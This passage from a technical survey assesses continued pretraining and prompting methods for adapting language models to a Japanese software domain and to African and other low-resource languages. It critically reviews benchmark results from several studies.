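If the passages improve the answers, the model could not recall the facts well enough by itself. If the conclusions improve them further, it could not do the reasoning. Any remaining failures come from the writing. The model answered each question ten times, and another model checked every answer against an expert's list of required points. In a trial of 100 answers, its verdict differed from the expert's on three.

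Tsunokake reports in *Is micro domain-adaptive pre-training for LLMs effective in real-world operations?*, an article for Hitachi, that adaptation fixed the recall step. After three passes over the documents, the adapted model did as well on the question alone as the unadapted model did with the relevant passages. Giving the adapted model those passages too didn't help further. The model also got better at short factual questions based on the manuals.

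But only 39% of its answers to the customer questions were correct. Giving the model the conclusions raised that share considerably, so its reasoning was still weak, and the remaining errors show that its writing was weak too. Part of the training only kept the writing from getting worse. When the researchers left out the general Japanese text or cut the fine-tuning from three passes to one, the model did worse even when given the conclusions.

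GPT-4o, with no JP1 training, got over 90% right when it was given the conclusions. Tsunokake and colleagues infer that a strong general model would be good enough if it could solve the first two steps. The 90% figure is probably too optimistic, because they wrote the conclusions from the same lists they used for grading, and they added guidance on how to construct the answer after a pilot in which GPT-4 failed three of the ten questions. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 are old models that do not reason at length before answering, so newer models may be better at the reasoning step.

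### Training on the manuals or searching them

In the Hitachi experiment, the unadapted model did as well with the right passages as the adapted model did without them. A perfect retrieval system would therefore have replaced the training, which took 80 hours on 24 graphics processors.

A real search system did not come close to that. A JP1 expert rated the answers of several models to 20 support questions.

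| Model | Not useful | Useful but contains false information | Very useful but needs changes | Ready to send |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 13 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 with retrieval | 13 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Adapted Qwen2.5 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

The number of useful answers stayed at seven with retrieval and rose to ten with adaptation. That difference could easily be due to chance, and all three additional useful answers contained false information. Retrieval produced one more "very useful" answer than adaptation.

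The gap between results with perfect and real search suggests that the system often failed to find the right passages. Customers describe a problem in their own words, and each question in the detailed test drew on an average of between four and five facts from the manuals. In the medical experiments, too, retrieved text helped much more when it contained the evidence for the answer. A company could try improving its search before paying for training, but better search would not fix the reasoning on these questions, because the unadapted Qwen2.5 failed most of the time even with the right passages in its prompt.

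## Twenty African languages

Hitachi's engineers could assume that their model already understood Japanese, but developers working with most African languages also have to improve the model's command of the language. People in Africa speak over 2,000 languages. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found that these languages make up less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2. Across 14 of the languages, the amount of text in FineWeb2 had a rank correlation of 0.85 with GPT-4o's accuracy at classifying topics and 0.64 with the quality of its translations, both relative to English.

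Adelani (2022), in *Natural Language Processing for African Languages*, traces the shortage partly to colonial suppression of African languages and weak government support since then. Even basic tools, such as keyboards that can type a language's full alphabet, are often missing.

### One model for each language or one for all

The first multilingual models were encoders such as XLM-R, whose pretraining data covered 100 languages, eight of them African. Researchers then continued pretraining on text in one African language at a time, which improved results but produced a separate model for each language.

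In *Adapting Pre-trained Language Models to African Languages via Multilingual Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Alabi, Adelani and colleagues (2022) instead trained a single XLM-R model on 17 African languages plus English, French and Arabic, and called it AfroXLMR. They then fine-tuned it on labelled examples in each language and compared it with the separate models. The scores are average F1 over five runs.

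| Task | Unadapted | All languages together | One model per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names | 79.2 | 81.8 | 82.3 |
| News topics | 74.6 | 78.2 | 78.4 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 71.5 | 72.8 | 73.1 |

One shared model did almost as well as up to 13 separate ones. With a larger version of XLM-R, the shared model scored slightly higher at finding names, 83.4 against 83.2.

AfroXLMR also improved on the three languages in the names test that were missing from its adaptation text, though only slightly on Luo. F1 rose from 79.7 to 82.9 in Luganda, from 63.9 to 67.4 in Wolof, and from 74.9 to 75.1 in Luo. The model was still trained on labelled examples in all three languages.

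The genre of the text mattered as well as its language. In another test, Alabi and colleagues used labelled English news but no labelled text in the African languages. They trained small add-on modules on unlabelled text in each language. Modules trained on news scored about four points higher at finding names in African news than modules trained mostly on Wikipedia.

### English text and translated text

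In *Lugha-Llama*, Buzaaba, Wettig and colleagues (2025) applied continued pretraining to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They trained three versions on 10 billion tokens each. For the first, they used text in 16 African languages and four widely used languages, including English. For the other two, they replaced 40% of that text with English web pages about educational subjects or mathematics.

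Three of the tests are human translations of standard English-language benchmarks. AfriMMLU has four-option knowledge questions, AfriMGSM has school mathematics problems, and AfriXNLI has three-option questions about whether one sentence follows from another. AfriQA tests question answering across languages.

| Training text | AfriMMLU | AfriMGSM | AfriXNLI | AfriQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 4.5 | 34.6 | 20.1 |
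| Multilingual text | 33.2 | 5.1 | 38.0 | 34.2 |
| With English educational pages | 34.3 | 5.0 | 37.9 | 30.3 |
| With English mathematics pages | 33.0 | 5.9 | 38.1 | 37.7 |

All three versions beat the base model, but the base model's scores were mostly very low. Guessing would score 25% on AfriMMLU and 33% on AfriXNLI. English educational text raised the AfriMMLU score by a further 1.1 points but lowered the AfriQA score by 3.9 points.

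To find out whether the English educational pages helped with African languages because of their language or their content, Buzaaba and colleagues had GPT-4o translate some of them into Swahili. A model trained only on ordinary Swahili text scored 41.0 on the Swahili version of AfriMMLU. Replacing 40% of that text with the English pages raised the score to 42.6, and replacing the same share with the translated pages raised it to 46.0.

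They conclude that the content matters more than the language, and that ordinary Swahili web text lacks much of what the English pages cover. This is plausible, but the gap between English and translated pages is only 17 questions out of 500. The two mixtures' average scores across all the African languages were almost the same.

### How AfriqueLLM balanced its training text

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AfriqueLLM*, trained six models on a larger collection of about 26 billion tokens. It covers 20 African languages, and also English, French, Portuguese and Arabic to limit forgetting. They added about a billion tokens each of Python code and mathematics pages. They also used GPT-4.1 to translate 324 million tokens of text into 17 of the African languages, covering ten subjects such as health and history, plus worked solutions to mathematics problems.

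The collection had 5.3 billion tokens of Afrikaans but only 258 million of Yoruba. If the researchers had used everything once, the models would have seen 21 times as much Afrikaans. They therefore capped the large languages and repeated the small ones. If a language has n tokens, the token counts in the paper fit this rule:

tokens used = min(1.07 billion, 4n)

Yoruba text therefore appeared four times, for a total of 1.03 billion tokens, while the models saw only a fifth of the Afrikaans text. Tswana, with 92 million tokens, reached only 368 million after four passes. The paper describes the limit as five passes, but its counts for these 20 languages match a limit of four. Buzaaba and colleagues had used the same sampling method and stopped at four because earlier work found no noticeable harm up to that point.

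The translated documents took up 11 million tokens in Shona and 76 million in Tigrinya, probably because the tokenizer cuts Tigrinya's script into much smaller pieces. Balancing the languages by token count may therefore leave Tigrinya with far less text than Shona.

### Which ingredients helped

To choose the mixture, Yu and colleagues trained Gemma 3 on several versions of it. They tried including parallel text, which pairs sentences with their translations. They started with a billion pairs from an existing collection and kept the four million with the highest automatic quality scores.

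The table gives results for the model with 12 billion parameters. The translation score comes from a model trained to predict how people would rate a translation.

| Training text | Translation | AfriMGSM | AfriMMLU | AfriXNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5 | 24.1 | 48.2 | 39.8 |
| Ordinary text in the 24 languages | 65.8 | 23.8 | 46.7 | 45.2 |
| Plus code, mathematics and parallel text | 65.9 | 27.8 | 48.5 | 42.5 |
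| Plus code, mathematics and machine-translated text | 66.2 | 30.9 | 48.5 | 44.6 |
| Plus all four | 65.8 | 29.6 | 48.3 | 43.3 |

Training on ordinary text improved translation by 13.3 points but lowered the AfriMMLU score by 1.5. Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to forgetting, since raw web text in small languages covers few subjects. Adding code, mathematics and machine-translated text returned the AfriMMLU score to its starting level and raised the mathematics score by seven points.

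It is less clear how much the machine-translated text contributed, because the researchers did not train the 12-billion-parameter model on code and mathematics alone. They did train the 4-billion-parameter model that way, and adding machine-translated text improved its translation score by 0.9 points and changed its other scores by 0.3 or less. Most of the recovery may therefore have come from the code and mathematics, although larger models could benefit more from the translations.

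Parallel text seems to have hurt the larger model. Adding it to the rest of the mixture lowered all four scores by 0.1 to 1.3 points. The researchers suggest that larger models are more sensitive to noisy data. But differences this small could also arise between two training runs on the same mixture, and the paper reports one score per mixture.

The table only weakly supports *AfriqueLLM*'s claim that the mixture had the most influence on the gains. Averaged over the four tests, ordinary text raised the 12-billion-parameter model's score by 4.2 points, and the chosen additions raised it by another 2.2. The smaller model gained 9.0 and 1.0 points, respectively.

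The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, also involved a trade-off. At the rate the researchers chose, the smaller Gemma scored 61.1 on translation and 34.7 on AfriMMLU. At a rate five times lower, it scored 57.5 and 37.2, so it kept more knowledge but learned the languages less well. At four times the chosen rate, its AfriMMLU score fell to 27.5, close to guessing.

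### Results for six models

Yu and colleagues then used the mixture with machine-translated text, but no parallel text, on six base models. They tested the models on seven tasks from AfroBench-Lite, a short version of a benchmark that covers 64 languages and 15 kinds of task, according to McGill NLP's *How Good are Large Language Models on African Languages?*. The seven are the four in the last table plus reading comprehension, topic classification and intent classification (recognising what a user wants). The prompts included five worked examples, or eight for mathematics.

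The African scores below are averages across all seven tasks and the languages in the training text. The English scores are averages across five tasks. The paper omits the smallest Qwen model from its English comparison, so that model's figures here are averages of its detailed scores, calculated in the same way.

| Model | African languages, before | After | English, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
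| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 35.3 | 49.4 | 68.1 | 60.6 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 40.3 | 47.9 | 59.1 | 56.6 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 54.8 | 58.8 | 76.9 | 71.2 |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 31.5 | 54.9 | 79.0 | 74.9 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 33.5 | 59.1 | 78.1 | 78.7 |
| Qwen 3, 14 billion | 40.3 | 63.6 | 83.4 | 79.9 |

Every model improved in the African languages, and the Qwen models improved by more than 23 points each. These gains were much larger than any in the medical exams, where the base models started with more relevant knowledge. Each model also tended to improve most in its weakest languages. For example, the larger Gemma gained 13.1 points in Oromo and 11.0 in Yoruba but lost 0.5 in Swahili, its best African language.

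Most of the larger Gemma's overall gain came from translation, and some of that may not reflect better knowledge of the languages. Without translation, its average rose by only 1.2 points, from 56.6 to 57.8. Before adaptation, it scored 11.5 when translating from Afrikaans into English, on a measure of overlap with a human translation, while Llama scored 74.2. But Gemma answered 90.7% of the Afrikaans reading comprehension questions correctly, so it could surely translate better than that and was probably producing output in the wrong form. The average counts only translation out of English, but the unadapted Gemma also scored below Llama when translating into Afrikaans. The Qwen gains do not have this problem, since the two larger models still gained over 20 points without translation.

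Some scores fell. The larger Gemma's accuracy at topic classification in African languages dropped from 79.2% to 75.1%. Llama lost 7.5 points in English, or 11% of its original score, and its largest loss was also in topic classification.

Yu and colleagues argue that Qwen models keep their English better than the others. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen did improve slightly in English, but only because its topic classification score rose from an unusually low 72.3% to 77.6%. The smallest Qwen lost 4.1 points in English, more than the smaller Gemma.

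The best adapted model, Qwen 3 with 14 billion parameters, outscored the unadapted Gemma 3 with 27 billion by 63.6 to 60.7, which is useful for someone with limited hardware. The adapted Qwen was clearly better at mathematics, by 45.0 to 35.4. But Gemma won on four of the seven tasks, and Qwen's overall lead shrinks to 0.8 points when translation is excluded.

The researchers also tested translation of ten-sentence passages from health documents, comparing their adapted models with a version of Llama fine-tuned on about 4,000 such passages. From English into five African languages, their adapted Llama scored 58.5 and the fine-tuned one 47.8. In the other direction, the fine-tuned Llama scored higher, at 68.0 to 57.3. The paper reports that continued pretraining beat fine-tuning in both directions, but for translation into English, only its larger Gemma and Qwen models did so, and they started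 from stronger base models.

### Does the base model's ability matter more than its languages?

Gemma 3 was the strongest model family in African languages before adaptation, but Qwen 3 was the strongest afterwards. Yu and colleagues conclude that a base model's general ability matters more than which languages it already covers. On this view, adaptation mostly lets a model do in Hausa or Zulu what it can already do in English.

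The six models fit this fairly well. The rank correlation between their English scores before adaptation and their African-language scores afterwards is 0.83. The correlation between their African-language scores before and after adaptation is −0.09, so a model's initial command of the languages barely predicts its rank after training.

In mathematics, for example, the largest Qwen solved 88% of the school problems in English before adaptation but only 17% of the African-language versions. After adaptation, it solved 45% of the African-language versions, while Llama, which had solved 54% of the English problems before adaptation, solved 18%.

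Six models from three families are too few to settle the question, though, and the families differ in training data and design as well as in English ability. Comparing two 4-billion-parameter Qwen models comes closer to isolating the effect of language coverage. Qwen 3.5 supports more languages than Qwen 3. Before adaptation, it scored 46.0 in the African languages, compared with 31.5 for Qwen 3, although its English score was about a point lower. After the same training, their scores in the African languages rose to 57.1 for Qwen 3.5 and 54.9 for Qwen 3.

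Prior coverage therefore helped, but the lead shrank from 14.5 points to 2.2. Qwen 3.5 kept a larger advantage in translation and intent classification and did slightly worse in mathematics. Giving it five times as much code and mathematics during adaptation raised its average to 58.3 and its mathematics score above Qwen 3's. The claim is best supported as advice for cases where 26 billion tokens of training text are available, because that much text can make up for a lot of missing coverage.

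### Languages left out of training

Yu and colleagues found that training Qwen 3.5 on 20 African languages did not make it better at other African languages. Its average score on those other languages was 32.3 before adaptation and 32.0 after, and the extra code and mathematics made no difference. If learning the 20 had helped with the others, developers would not need text in every African language.

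They then added 30 more languages to the training text, and the average rose to 48.6. The average for the original 20 stayed at 58.3. The 30 added languages together had only about 300 million tokens, which the researchers repeated five times.

AfroBench-Lite covers only five of the 30 languages, so the result provides little evidence about the rest. The averages below come from the paper's detailed scores. Both training runs used the larger amount of code and mathematics. The averages for Ewe and Twi exclude reading comprehension, which the benchmark does not test in those languages.

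| Language | Text available (million tokens) | Unadapted | Trained on the 20 languages | With 30 more languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luganda | 42 | 32.9 | 43.4 | 52.9 |
| Lingala | 24 | 34.3 | 32.9 | 52.4 |
| Ewe | 18 | 27.4 | 25.6 | 44.2 |
| Wolof | 18 | 36.4 | 29.9 | 45.3 |
| Twi | 11 | 28.0 | 26.5 | 46.2 |

The average stayed flat, but performance rose sharply in Luganda and fell sharply in Wolof. Luganda is a Bantu language closely related to Kinyarwanda, one of the original 20, while Wolof has no close relative among them. Lingala is also a Bantu language but did not benefit, so belonging to the same broad family is evidently not enough.

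The loss in Wolof is a case of negative transfer. AfroXLMR, by contrast, improved in Wolof without training on unlabelled Wolof text. The main difference is probably that Alabi and colleagues fine-tuned their model on labelled Wolof examples. Buzaaba and colleagues had no such examples either, and *Lugha-Llama* reports no gain on the same five languages when they were missing from its training text.

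Small amounts of text were surprisingly effective. The model's score on Twi rose by almost 20 points with 11 million tokens of Twi text, less than a twentieth of what was available in Yoruba. Some of that gain may depend on the related languages in the mixture, since the researchers didn't train the model on Twi alone. They left out five other languages with at most 541,000 tokens each, and these languages may need a different approach.

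Akera, Ouma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sunflower* for adapting models to one region's languages at a time instead of starting with Africa's most widely spoken languages. They built models with 14 and 32 billion parameters for Uganda from Qwen 3, and report the best comprehension to date in most of the country's languages. The improvement in Luganda suggests that a regional approach could work partly because neighbouring languages are often closely related.

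### Comparison with commercial models

In the revised version of *AfroBench* (2023), GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about 13 points higher than Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, the best open model tested. Azime and colleagues published newer AfroBench-Lite scores in October 2026, but the commercial models included are still fairly old. GPT-4.1 averaged 67.0 in African languages, Gemini 2.0 Flash 66.5 and the unadapted Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters 52.6.

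GPT-4.1 is probably well ahead of the adapted Qwen, despite the small gap between their scores of 67.0 and 63.6. Those scores aren't directly comparable because the adapted Qwen's comes from Yu and colleagues' tests, which covered different languages and measured translation differently. Both sets of tests included the same Gemma model, which GPT-4.1 led by 14.4 points and the adapted Qwen led by 2.9, with Gemma scoring 60.7 in Yu and colleagues' tests.

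Prompting can also distort the comparison. Lugha-Llama averaged 21.0 in Azime and colleagues' table and scored 22.4% on reading comprehension in English. Yu and colleagues measured 84.5% on the same task with five worked examples in the prompt. The low score may therefore reflect the form of the model's answers, as with some of the medical models.

*AfrIFact* (2026) compares some of the adapted models with a newer commercial one. The task is to check claims about African culture and news against supplied evidence. The scores are averages over African languages with two prompt settings.

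| Model | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters, adapted | 34.7 | 39.0 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion, ordinary chat version | 52.3 | 56.9 |
| Qwen 3, 14 billion, adapted | 35.0 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.9 | 83.0 |

The adapted Qwen was about 12 points behind GPT-5.2 even in its better setting. Its English score rose from 35.4 in the first setting to 99.9 in the second, so its low score in the first was mainly due to not understanding the task. The adapted Gemma did worse than the ordinary chat version in both settings. Yu and colleagues released their models without instruction training because good instruction data in African languages is scarce. Without that training, a user who wants a chatbot may be better off with the ordinary chat version of Gemma, despite its lower AfroBench score.

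Commercial models also have weaknesses in these languages. In *AfriSUD* (2026), a collection of African-language sentences annotated for grammar, Gemini 3.1 Pro tagged 82.6% of words with the right part of speech when given one worked example. It correctly identified both the word each word depends on and the type of relation for only 51.9% of words.

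## Languages with very little text

The five African languages that Yu and colleagues left out of their training text had at most 541,000 tokens each. Many other languages have as little, which brings further problems. The language may use a script the model has never processed, or the model may split its words into many fragments. All the available text may come from one source, often the Bible. There may be few or no tests to show whether adaptation has worked.

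Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026), in *BYOL*, sort languages by how many words they have in FineWeb2 and suggest an approach for each group.

| Words in FineWeb2 | Suggested approach |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 million | Translate to and from English |
| 5 million to 2 billion | Continued pretraining, then fine-tuning |
| 2 billion to 100 billion | Light fine-tuning |
| Over 100 billion | Existing models already work well |

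They describe the boundaries as indicative. The lowest one may be too high, because Yu and colleagues raised scores in Twi by almost 20 points with 11 million tokens (probably around 5 million words), although their training text also included related languages.

### Unfamiliar scripts and fragmented words

Models split text with a tokenizer, which has a fixed vocabulary of common letter sequences called tokens. Developers build this vocabulary before pretraining, and it mostly reflects the languages with the most text. A common English word is usually one token, while a word in a rare language may become five or six. These shorter tokens also occur in many unrelated words, so each gives little information about the word's meaning. The text also takes up more of the prompt and takes more computation to process.

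An older encoder's vocabulary could lack a whole script. *How to Adapt Your Pretrained Multilingual Model to 1600 Languages* (Ebrahimi and Kann, 2021) found that XLM-R turned 95% of Coptic tokens other than spaces into the same "unknown" token, so the model received similar input for nearly every sentence. Newer models usually avoid this by splitting unfamiliar characters into bytes, the units in which computers store text, but one character can then take several tokens.

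Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, looked for a link between vocabulary and translation quality in 15 models and 22 language pairs. They tokenised 3,000 passages in each language and calculated:

activation rate = distinct tokens used / tokens in the vocabulary

Arabic used 2,469 of the 151,669 tokens in one Qwen3 model, a rate of 1.6%. Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew had notably low rates in nearly every model, and translation quality dropped on language pairs that included them. The correlation between a pair's combined rate and its translation quality ranged from 0.32 to 0.72, depending on the model.

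Qian and Scherrer acknowledge that this does not establish a cause. A language with little training text tends to have both a low activation rate and poor translations, even if the tokens do no harm. The rate is also an imperfect measure of the amount of training text. BLOOMZ's developers published each language's share of the training text. In that model, Gujarati has a higher activation rate than Tamil (2.3% against 1.7%) but only about a seventh as much text.

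Models that reason at length before answering produced more reasoning when they translated into languages with little text. For a small Qwen3 model, language pairs with more reasoning tended to improve more over the version without reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). For DeepSeek-V3.2, pairs with more reasoning tended to improve less (a correlation of −0.98), so longer reasoning is not a dependable substitute for training text.

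### Adapting an encoder with the New Testament

The New Testament exists in far more languages than Wikipedia does. Ebrahimi and Kann used a collection of Bibles in 1,611 languages to test whether about 8,000 verses, or 400,000 tokens, were enough to adapt XLM-R to a new language. They chose 30 languages that were missing from XLM-R's pretraining data. After adapting the model to each language, they trained it on labelled data in English only and tested it on the target language.

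They compared five methods. The simplest was continued pretraining on the verses with masked modelling. The second paired each verse with its English translation, so that the model could use either language to fill in the blanks. The third alternated between these two methods. The fourth, vocabulary extension, added as many as 30,000 new tokens from the target language before training. The fifth trained adapters.

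| Method | Parts of speech, accuracy (10 languages) | Names, F1 (22 languages) |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 36.9 | 43.0 |
| Continued pretraining | 54.6 | 47.3 |
| Continued pretraining on paired verses | 53.2 | 49.3 |
| Alternating between the two | 52.5 | 46.9 |
| Vocabulary extension | 47.7 | 42.4 |
| Adapters | 45.9 | 41.1 |

Continued pretraining gave the best results on both tasks. Extending the vocabulary to avoid fragmented words requires the model to learn each new token from scratch. If 20,000 new tokens share 400,000 occurrences, each appears 20 times on average, and many appear only once or twice. In Coptic, the new tokens solved the problem of "unknown" tokens, but accuracy stayed at about 4%, below the 6% expected from guessing.

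The gains were much larger for parts of speech than for names, probably because the Bible contains plenty of ordinary grammar but few modern people, companies or places. Continued pretraining on the verses even lowered the Yoruba score for names from 52.9 to 38.8.

Ebrahimi and Kann tested the effect of genre in Bashkir, Chechen and Chuvash, which are all written in Cyrillic. They replaced the New Testament with the same amount of Wikipedia text, and also tried labelled Russian in place of labelled English. These are the average F1 scores for recognising names, with ordinary continued pretraining.

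| Labelled data | No adaptation | New Testament | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.7 | 38.9 | 45.4 |
| Russian | 49.7 | 50.7 | 61.5 |

Replacing the labelled English with labelled Russian, without any adaptation, helped more than keeping the English and adapting to either kind of unlabelled text. Russian shares a script and some vocabulary with all three languages. With Russian labels, adapting to the New Testament added only one point, while adapting to Wikipedia added almost 12. The test data also came from Wikipedia, so the larger gain reflects the benefit of matching the genre, and other modern text might have helped less.

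Around the same time, other researchers tried to make up for missing text with other resources. In *Specializing Multilingual Language Models*, Chau and Smith (2021) tested vocabulary extension and converting text to a different script in nine languages, and concluded that both were viable. In *Expanding Pretrained Models to Thousands More Languages via Lexicon-based Adaptation*, Wang, Ruder and Neubig (2022) used dictionaries, which cover more languages than Wikipedia or the Bible, to adapt models to 19 languages. They report gains of up to 15 points where they had no ordinary text and up to 5 where they had some.

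### Rewritten and translated text for Chichewa and Māori

Zamir and colleagues tested continued pretraining on two languages from their second group, Chichewa (spoken in Malawi) and Māori (an Indigenous language of New Zealand). They started from Gemma 3, the model that did best at translating English sentences into Chichewa and back. This test needs no Chichewa reference text, but it can mislead because a model that returned the English unchanged both times would get a perfect score.

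FineWeb2's text in these languages contains formatting errors and incoherent passages, so the researchers had a large language model rewrite every document to make it clearer and expand on its subject. They did the same with English educational pages and translated some of those pages with Microsoft's commercial translator. To see which steps helped, they trained the 4-billion-parameter model on four data mixtures, for Chichewa only. The scores are averages over 12 Chichewa tests and a separate set of English tests.

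| Training text | Chichewa | English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 65.2 |
| Raw Chichewa | 48.8 | 64.6 |
| Refined Chichewa | 49.4 | 65.2 |
| Refined Chichewa and refined English | 49.6 | 65.4 |
| The same, plus refined English translated into Chichewa | 51.8 | 65.3 |

The raw text alone provided about three quarters of the total gain. Refining it added 0.7 points, the English pages 0.2 and the translated pages 2.2. Buzaaba and colleagues also found that educational pages helped Swahili more after translation. In this experiment, though, the translated pages added more Chichewa to the mixture, so the benefit may come from the extra Chichewa rather than from their educational content.

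The researchers used the full mixture for the final models, with about 433 million tokens for Chichewa and 745 million for Māori.

| Parameters | Chichewa, before | After | Māori, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 32.0 | 39.2 | 30.3 | 37.7 |
| 4 billion | 40.0 | 51.8 | 36.1 | 47.7 |
| 12 billion | 50.7 | 57.3 | 44.9 | 51.8 |

These gains are large, but machine translation may have inflated them. Nine of the 12 tests were machine-translated, as was much of the training text, so the models may partly have adapted to translated language. The 4-billion-parameter model gained an average of 12.2 points on the nine machine-translated Chichewa tests, compared with 4.5 and 7.2 points on the two question-answering tests that people had translated. The tests also differ in subject and difficulty, so translation may not explain the whole difference.

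Training all the weights worked better than low-rank updates. In Chichewa, full training scored 51.8, while low-rank updates scored between 43.6 and 49.6, depending on how many weights were trained.

To make a chat model, Zamir and colleagues fine-tuned the adapted model on instructions and then merged it with Gemma's own chat version. For Chichewa, the merged weights were:

base + 0.4 × (Gemma chat − base) + 0.6 × (Chichewa chat − base)

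Merging restored most of the ability the Chichewa model had lost in other languages, along with some safety behaviour. On ToxiGen, an English test about toxic statements, Gemma's chat version scored 81.5, the unmerged Chichewa model 42.5 and the merged one 77.6. The researchers did not run safety tests in Chichewa.

The merged 4-billion-parameter model averaged 50.9 in Chichewa, slightly above the 49.9 of Gemma's 27-billion-parameter chat version. But when GPT-5 compared the two models' answers to 1,000 reading questions, it rated the larger model's answers better 53% of the time.

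### Translating into English first

For the languages with the least text, Zamir and colleagues suggest translating the user's question into English, having a strong general model answer it, and translating the answer back. They tried this with Inuktitut, an Inuit language of northern Canada. They trained a small translation model for each direction on the bilingual record of Nunavut's legislature, news articles, children's books and machine-translated text.

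On BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation, their model scored 32.8 from Inuktitut into English. Microsoft's translator scored 29.2, and GPT-5 scored 14.8 with five worked examples. From English into Inuktitut, the three systems scored 16.3, 11.9 and 5.6, respectively.

GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 lost over half their accuracy on knowledge questions when the questions were in Inuktitut instead of English. Translating the questions into English first recovered 11.5 to 14.6 points. That is a useful gain, but the questions were multiple-choice, so the experiment did not test translating answers back into Inuktitut, which is harder. Inuktitut also has an unusual advantage because its parliamentary record provides many translated sentences. A language with only a New Testament would have far fewer, all from the same book.

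### Grammar rules and banned words in a prompt

Another option is to leave the model unchanged and describe the language in the prompt. Devadiga and Chopra (2026) did this for Tulu in *Making Large Language Models Speak Tulu*. Tulu has over two million speakers in coastal Karnataka, India, but very little text online. It is related to Kannada, the region's dominant language, and people often write it in the same script. When asked in Kannada script to answer in Tulu, Gemini 2.0 Flash usually answered entirely in Kannada. The paper reports that this happened in 176 of 200 answers (88%), although its design gave this condition only 50 questions.

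The researchers therefore used Latin letters, with marks for sounds that ordinary romanisation leaves out. This also reduced tokens per word from 3.2 to 1.4. The final prompt, about 2,800 tokens long, listed 50 Kannada words to avoid, each with its Tulu equivalent, followed by tables of Tulu grammar, sample conversations and a checklist for the model to go through before answering.

The table shows results on 100 test questions. "Kannada" is the percentage of answers that contain a Kannada word from the researchers' watchlist, and "grammar" is the percentage accuracy according to an automatic checker.

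| Prompt | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Kannada | Grammar | GPT-4o, Kannada | Grammar | Llama 3.1 70B, Kannada | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple request for Tulu | 75 | 25 | 80 | 20 | 82 | 15 |
| With grammar rules | 28 | 63 | 32 | 62 | 35 | 58 |
| With banned words too | 10 | 72 | 12 | 70 | 15 | 65 |
| Full prompt | 5 | 85 | 7 | 82 | 6 | 78 |

The final Kannada figures are too favourable. The watchlist has 50 words and the prompt bans 50, so the measure largely checks whether the model obeyed the ban. It would miss any Kannada words that are not on the watchlist. The grammar checker likewise uses the rules given in the prompt.

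Two results don't depend on the banned words. Grammar rules cut Kannada intrusion by more than half before the researchers added the ban. Three Tulu speakers, who did not know which prompt had produced each answer, gave higher average ratings for vocabulary (from 1.7 to 4.4 out of 5) and grammar (from 2.1 to 4.3). Fluency rose less, from 2.0 to 3.6, and the answers often sounded translated.

The models clearly used the rules. When the researchers swapped case endings and gave the wrong verb forms in the rules, Gemini's grammar score fell from 85% to 38%. As a rough comparison, a small model fine-tuned on a limited Tulu dataset scored 76% on grammar and used Kannada words in 8% of answers, close to the prompted models' results.

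Grammar rules looked less useful in an earlier study, *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024). Aycock, Stap and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash a grammar book for Kalamang, a recently documented language absent from the model's training data. They split the book into explanations and translated example sentences, tested each part separately, and scored the model's translations by their overlap with a human translation.

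| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples, as printed in the book | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Sentence pairs only | 26.6 | 33.1 |
| Sentence pairs with grammatical labels | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

Aycock and colleagues conclude that nearly all the benefit came from the examples, which make up less than a fifth of the book. The table supports this for translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, adding grammatical labels to the words of each example gained 7.1 points, so some grammatical information helped, but the model seems to have used it better as labels than as prose. A small translation model fine-tuned on the book's sentence pairs came within 0.2 points of Gemini with the whole book.

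The two studies are compatible. A textbook for linguists is much harder to apply than a page of verb tables. Devadiga and Chopra also scored grammar directly, whereas overlap with a reference translation depends mostly on choosing the right words. Aycock and colleagues did find that a summary of Kalamang's grammatical features helped the model tell correct sentences from scrambled ones.

### Replacing English words with dictionary translations

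In *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions* (2026), Sedova, Schluter and colleagues trained small models from scratch on text that was 97.5% English and 2.5% target language. Before training, they replaced many of the English words with translations from Wiktionary. For example, "Combine the lamb with the onion mixture" became "Kombinieren der Lamm mit der Zwiebel mixture". The German is ungrammatical, but the aim was only to make words from both languages appear in the same contexts.

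They first simulated scarcity by limiting German, French, Chinese and Hindi to about 340 million tokens each. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, replacing words throughout most of the English text raised average scores in these languages by 0.7 to 1.2 points over training on unmodified English, but lowered English scores by 1.3 to 3.5 points. Replacing words only in science pages harmed English scores much less, but gave smaller gains in the other languages and a slight loss in Hindi.

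The results for four African languages were mixed.

| Language | English words replaced (%) | Unmodified English | Words replaced throughout | Words replaced in science pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 29.6 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 50.1 |
| Amharic | 13.3 | 42.0 | 41.6 | 41.0 |
| Yoruba | 8.2 | 40.0 | 40.8 | 38.8 |
| Igbo | 6.1 | 61.6 | 60.4 | 60.4 |

One reason is that the dictionaries were small, especially for the languages that most needed the method. The researchers aimed to replace 70% of words and replaced 50% to 56% in the four larger languages, but only 6.1% in Igbo. Yoruba's dictionary had about 670 entries, 1.4% the size of the German one.

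### How large a gain has to be

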